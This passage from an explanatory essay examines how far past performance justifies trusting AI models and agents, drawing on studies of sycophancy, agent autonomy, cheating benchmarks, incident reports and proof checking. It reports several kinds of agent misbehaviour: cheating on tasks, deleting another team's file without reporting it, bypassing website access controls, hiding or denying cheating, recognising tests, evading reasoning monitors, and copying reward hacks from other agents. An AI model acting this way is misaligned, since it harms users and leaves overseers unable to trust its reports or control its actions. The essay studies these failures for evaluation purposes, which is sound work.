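Users may also rate a model lower for being accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. In a separate test that repeatedly pressed the model to accept wrong answers, the version instructed to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than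 the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) likewise found that people did not want more sycophancy than they already got. In their experiment, 1,500 people made decisions with or without a chatbot's advice, and those who used a more sycophantic version found it less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, but still made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

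### Critics, debates and more time

Raters can catch more mistakes if they have more time. In Wen and colleagues' story task, groups of three to five people determined the correct answers by reading without a time limit. This is too expensive to do for the huge number of answers that training requires, so researchers have tried using other models to help raters.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions from the same collection of stories. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and a judge who had not read it chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, probably because each debater had an opponent who could expose false claims, whereas raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment heard only one side.

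Critique by a single model can help too. Also in 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out mistakes in code. These models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports.

Suppose a critic exposed half of the wrong programs that Wen and colleagues' raters approved after training, without making raters reject any correct ones. The raters would then approve 24% of wrong programs instead of 47.9%, and the upper limit on the likelihood ratio would double from 2.1 to 4.2. Wen and colleagues caution that most studies of such aids have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic, like a hidden test suite, also stops being an independent check once developers train a model against it.

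## AI agents: delegation on the strength of past performance

A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an AI agent acts through tools, so it may delete files or send a payment before anyone checks. Users can approve each action themselves, but an agent may take hundreds in an afternoon, and many users soon let it do more on its own. How much they let it do depends largely on how well it has worked so far.

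### How trust grows with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

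Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. The news site The Decoder considers the increase small. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and many others had different causes, such as the agent being slow. If the same share applies to experienced users, they informed or corrected the agent in about 3% of turns.

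The growth in trust is weak evidence that the agent deserved it. People who had a bad experience may have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave a larger share of satisfied users in the experienced group. Some users may also have changed the setting just because the prompts annoyed them.

In a smaller study, *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners at a large software company after each had used an agent to write design documents. Their trust also depended partly on how many reliable documents they had seen the agent produce. But 11 of them rejected output that no human had reviewed, and one warned that reviewers might skip the review because the documents looked so polished.

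People who review an agent's actions one at a time often skip the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one prompt in each session asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

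The testers approved 86.4% of the unsafe commands, so even if they had approved every safe one, their approval would have been only about 1.16 times as likely for a safe command as for an unsafe one. An automatic check, in which another model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same unsafe commands, so its approval could be up to about 9 times as likely for a safe command. Anthropic published these figures to support making the automatic check the default, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

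### A new model under a familiar name

An agent's record comes from one model with particular tools and instructions. Developers release new models every few months, and the model inside a product may change while a user keeps using it.

Users seem to carry their trust in one model over to the next. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust is one reason for it.

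The behaviour of models can change much more abruptly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

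| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan reported on the two Gemini 4 models, both from Google, six days apart, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper ones, so the last row does not cleanly compare an old version with a new one. Still, a firm that had used any of these models for a year would learn little from its own records about how often another would cheat. It could learn more by keeping a set of past tasks with known outcomes and running each new model on them before switching.

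### Records made mostly of code

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that Anthropic's models took through tools for its business customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Agents have therefore built their record mainly on work where tests catch many mistakes and programmers can undo most of the rest. This record is weak support for letting them manage patient records or trade shares.

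Supervision also varies with the task, with humans involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People who help with a task are partly responsible for its success, so an agent that has done well on supervised work may do worse alone.

Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make a related point about a single patch in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it can catch a mistake, but if the agent adds it without review, nobody may notice the mistake until the program fails in use. The user therefore needs stronger evidence before letting the agent add it unreviewed.

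### Failures that nobody noticed

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest incidents all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. At the end of July, its records would therefore have overstated how well its agents behaved in June.

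In one of these cases, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model grading the work marked some of the responses incorrect and others correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that a scoring program that misses the cheating "pays out anyway", which makes the same cheat more likely next time. Training can therefore make undetected cheating more common. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation.

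Agents can also hide what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, 25 of which also involved some deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for each model. Rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The cheating included looking up published answers and attacking systems outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked, so asking an agent is not a reliable check either.

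AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. If a user later gives it a similar task without that flaw, it will do worse than the user expected.

Lists of incidents don't solve the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. The collection includes only behavior that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so it cannot give a failure rate.

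A better approach is to make failures easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program can tell whether an agent has used one. It therefore doesn't rely on human inspectors or AI judges, who can both miss cheating. The method resembles planting faults in a program to check its test suite, and it has a similar limit, because an agent may cheat in a way that nobody thought to plant.

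In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from philosophy. Trust is justified if it rests on good evidence and well-grounded if it matches how reliable the system is. A manager who has seen a year of clean logs may be justified in trusting an agent, but if the logs leave out the agent's failures, her trust is not well-grounded.

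### Tests that the agent recognizes

If an agent behaves well when it recognizes a test but badly in some other situations, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves at work. Unlike a conventional program, a capable model can often detect from small details, such as invented company names or unusually convenient files, that a task is artificial.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its published safety assessment, found more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same model had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. That low rate may be genuine, but it would be stronger evidence if the model could not distinguish Gray Swan's scenarios from real work.

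Suppose a bad agent misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it does not recognize as tests and never misbehaves in a test it recognizes. A good agent always behaves well. The table gives the evidence from 50 clean tests, assuming the agent recognizes each test independently with the same probability.

| Chance of recognizing a test | Chance that the bad agent passes all 50 | Likelihood ratio in favour of the good agent |
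|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

If the agent recognizes 90% of the tests, only about five of the 50 are real tests of its behaviour. A developer can get more evidence by making tests harder to recognize, or by examining a random sample of the agent's real tasks without telling it which ones. Running more tests of the same kind helps much less, and not at all in the last row.

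### A million outputs from one model

Popular agents quickly build up enormous track records. But when a thousand people use the same model, their copies tend to fail in the same situations.

Suppose 1,000 firms each use a copy of one model to pay 1,000 invoices, and all million payments are correct. If these were independent trials, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 3 in a million. But the model treats the last two digits of amounts in Japanese yen as cents, which yen doesn't have in everyday use, so it pays a hundredth of what is owed. None of the million invoices was in yen, so the payments would all have been correct with or without this fault, and their likelihood ratio is 1. The next month, a large supplier starts billing in yen, and 300 firms underpay it in the same week. If each firm had employed its own bookkeeper, a few might have made this mistake, but it is very unlikely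 that 300 would have.

The record would be only slightly better evidence if yen invoices arrived at random. If one invoice in ten million is in yen, the faulty model has a 90% chance of paying the first million correctly. A model without the fault would be only 1.1 times as likely to produce that record.

Statisticians have a rough correction for data in which similar cases tend to have similar results. Suppose the n trials fall into groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between results in the same group. The record is then worth about as much as

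n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The table applies this to a million invoices of 1,000 kinds, with 1,000 invoices of each kind.

| Correlation within a kind, ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

A correlation of only 0.01 removes 91% of the value of the record. Even the figure in the last row is optimistic for yen, because it rests on the assumption that future invoices will come from the same mix of kinds as past ones.

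The same correction applies to one of Anthropic's safety tests, in which a company called Trajectory Labs tested agents with prompt injection attacks. These attacks hide instructions in web pages or files to try to get the agent to follow them. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with the automatic check switched on. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.4%. But there were only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario gave the same result, the limit would be about 4%. An attacker who finds one attack that works can also use it against every copy of the model, much as the xz backdoor would have opened many machines at once.

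Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw a cheat get accepted also cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

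These results cast doubt on two common safeguards. Testing each agent alone can badly underestimate how often a team will cheat, and catching a cheat does not stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it. A second opinion from a different model helps only if that model stays independent, so a reviewing agent should probably not see how earlier agents solved the task.

Sharing one model does make faults easier to correct, but only if someone notices and reports them. Once one firm reports its yen mistake, the other 999 can be warned and the developer can correct every copy at once. A thousand bookkeepers would each have to learn the lesson separately.

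### Low risk for the wrong reason

Developers also use past behaviour to argue that their models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend.

METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring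 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Why the risk is low affects how long it will stay low. A model may have a record without catastrophes because it would never try to cause serious harm, or because it would try but could not succeed. The first explanation gives some reason to expect a much more capable successor to be safe, provided the developer trained it in a similar way, but the second gives none. METR's position therefore supports using the models of July 2026 more than it supports giving their successors greater freedom.

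Holden Karnofsky described a similar difficulty in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), which he called the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and finds out how they really feel once they have it. Developers test AI systems while humans are in control. They want to know how the systems would behave with enough power to ignore humans, but cannot safely give them that power to find out.

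Developers can extend an agent's freedom in small steps, as regulators let an aircraft fleet grow while its record improves. This allows someone to catch a badly disposed agent early if it also misbehaves when the stakes are low. Many of the incidents OpenAI published involved low-stakes misbehavior, which made them useful warnings. Small steps give much less protection against an agent that behaves well until it has more to gain, like the eBay seller who completed seven honest auctions before his 25 frauds. A developer that relies on small steps needs other evidence that its agent will not do this.

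### Reputation for the producer

Some agents make things that have no record because each one is new. *ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write a specialized program for each customer. In one application, the agents wrote programs that run a particular language model quickly on a particular chip. The median program took 47 rounds of work and cost $177. Each program may only ever have one customer, so people can't come to trust it through years of wide use, as they could with OpenBSD or a family recipe.

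In a November 2026 proposal, He and colleagues suggest judging whether the system that produces the programs can be trusted, as well as testing each program. The system would build a reputation from its past deliveries. In fields that need it, the system would also have to meet minimum requirements before it could supply anything, as doctors need a licence. Independent bodies could certify that how it produces and tests programs meets a standard for particular kinds of work.

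This gives the user a much larger sample. If independent checks of a random 300 of a system's past programs found no faults, the 3/n rule would put the share of faulty programs below 1%, even though the next program is new. He and colleagues also want the system to store each delivered program with a record of how the agents made it. A buyer could then see whether the program was the first candidate or the best of fifty. To avoid survivorship bias, the archive should also include jobs that ended without a usable program.

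However, the proposal also has the system use its archive to train its own model and improve its own tools. After each improvement, the system's reputation rests on the work of an earlier version. A human workshop also changes as people leave and learn, but a new model can change every later product at once. Certifiers would need to repeat at least some tests after each major update.

Reputation also gives the company behind a system a reason to be careful, as long as it expects to stay in business and cannot easily start again under another name. But customers will soon notice if a program is slow, while they may never notice if its numbers are slightly wrong. Its reputation may therefore reflect speed better than accuracy, just as baseball-card sellers' ratings reflected delivery better than the condition of the cards. He et al. don't want to rely on reputation alone because users cannot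 judge some qualities even after use.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) accept that people cannot inspect everything agents produce. They suggest that developers instead examine whether there is enough evidence to rely on an agent's output. But evidence the agent writes may be merely persuasive, like the arguments that misled raters who had three minutes to judge a story. In mathematics, an agent can provide better evidence by writing a proof in a form that a computer checks step by step, because good writing does not affect the result.

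In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer proof checking among mathematicians. Lean is a language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results already proved.

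A reader does not need the model's record to trust a proof that Lean has accepted. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on 372. With most of the filters described so far, that many failures would be a reason for doubt, but an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing Lean's check. A proof that passes is no less reliable for being picked out of a million attempts, whereas the same search with an ordinary test suite would eventually find a wrong patch that passes.

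For the other 55%, or roughly 400 manuscripts, readers must either trust the model or have a mathematician check the work. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean immediately rejects a step with a wrong sign, but a tired referee may miss it. Readers also can't assume that the unchecked papers are as reliable as the checked ones. The checked papers may cover the problems that were easiest to write in Lean, and trying to write the others in Lean may have exposed errors in some of them.

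Readers of a checked proof must still take some things on trust, mainly that the statement it proves is the one intended. For convenience, Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero. Lean therefore accepts a proof that "there is a number x for which 1/x = 0", with x = 0, although the claim is false in ordinary mathematics. An expert would spot this in a single line, but division by zero may be much harder to see in a statement that depends on fifty new definitions. If an agent writes both the statement and the proof, a long search may find a statement that is easy to prove but only looks like the one people wanted.

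Someone must therefore read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. The reader should also use Lean to list the axioms the proof uses, since an author can add an extra one or leave a marked gap. The kernel could also contain a mistake, but it is small, many people have relied on it, and a second checker with different code can repeat its work. With a checked proof, readers trust a few tools with a long record instead of trusting each new result. That record is relevant because the tools do the same job every time.

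Proofs can also cover some of what agents do outside mathematics. A developer could prove that a payment program never pays more than the amount on an approved invoice. The proof would rule out that error for every invoice and every copy of the program, including invoices in yen if the proved statement defines the amount correctly. But it would not show that the invoice was genuine or that the supplier had delivered the goods.
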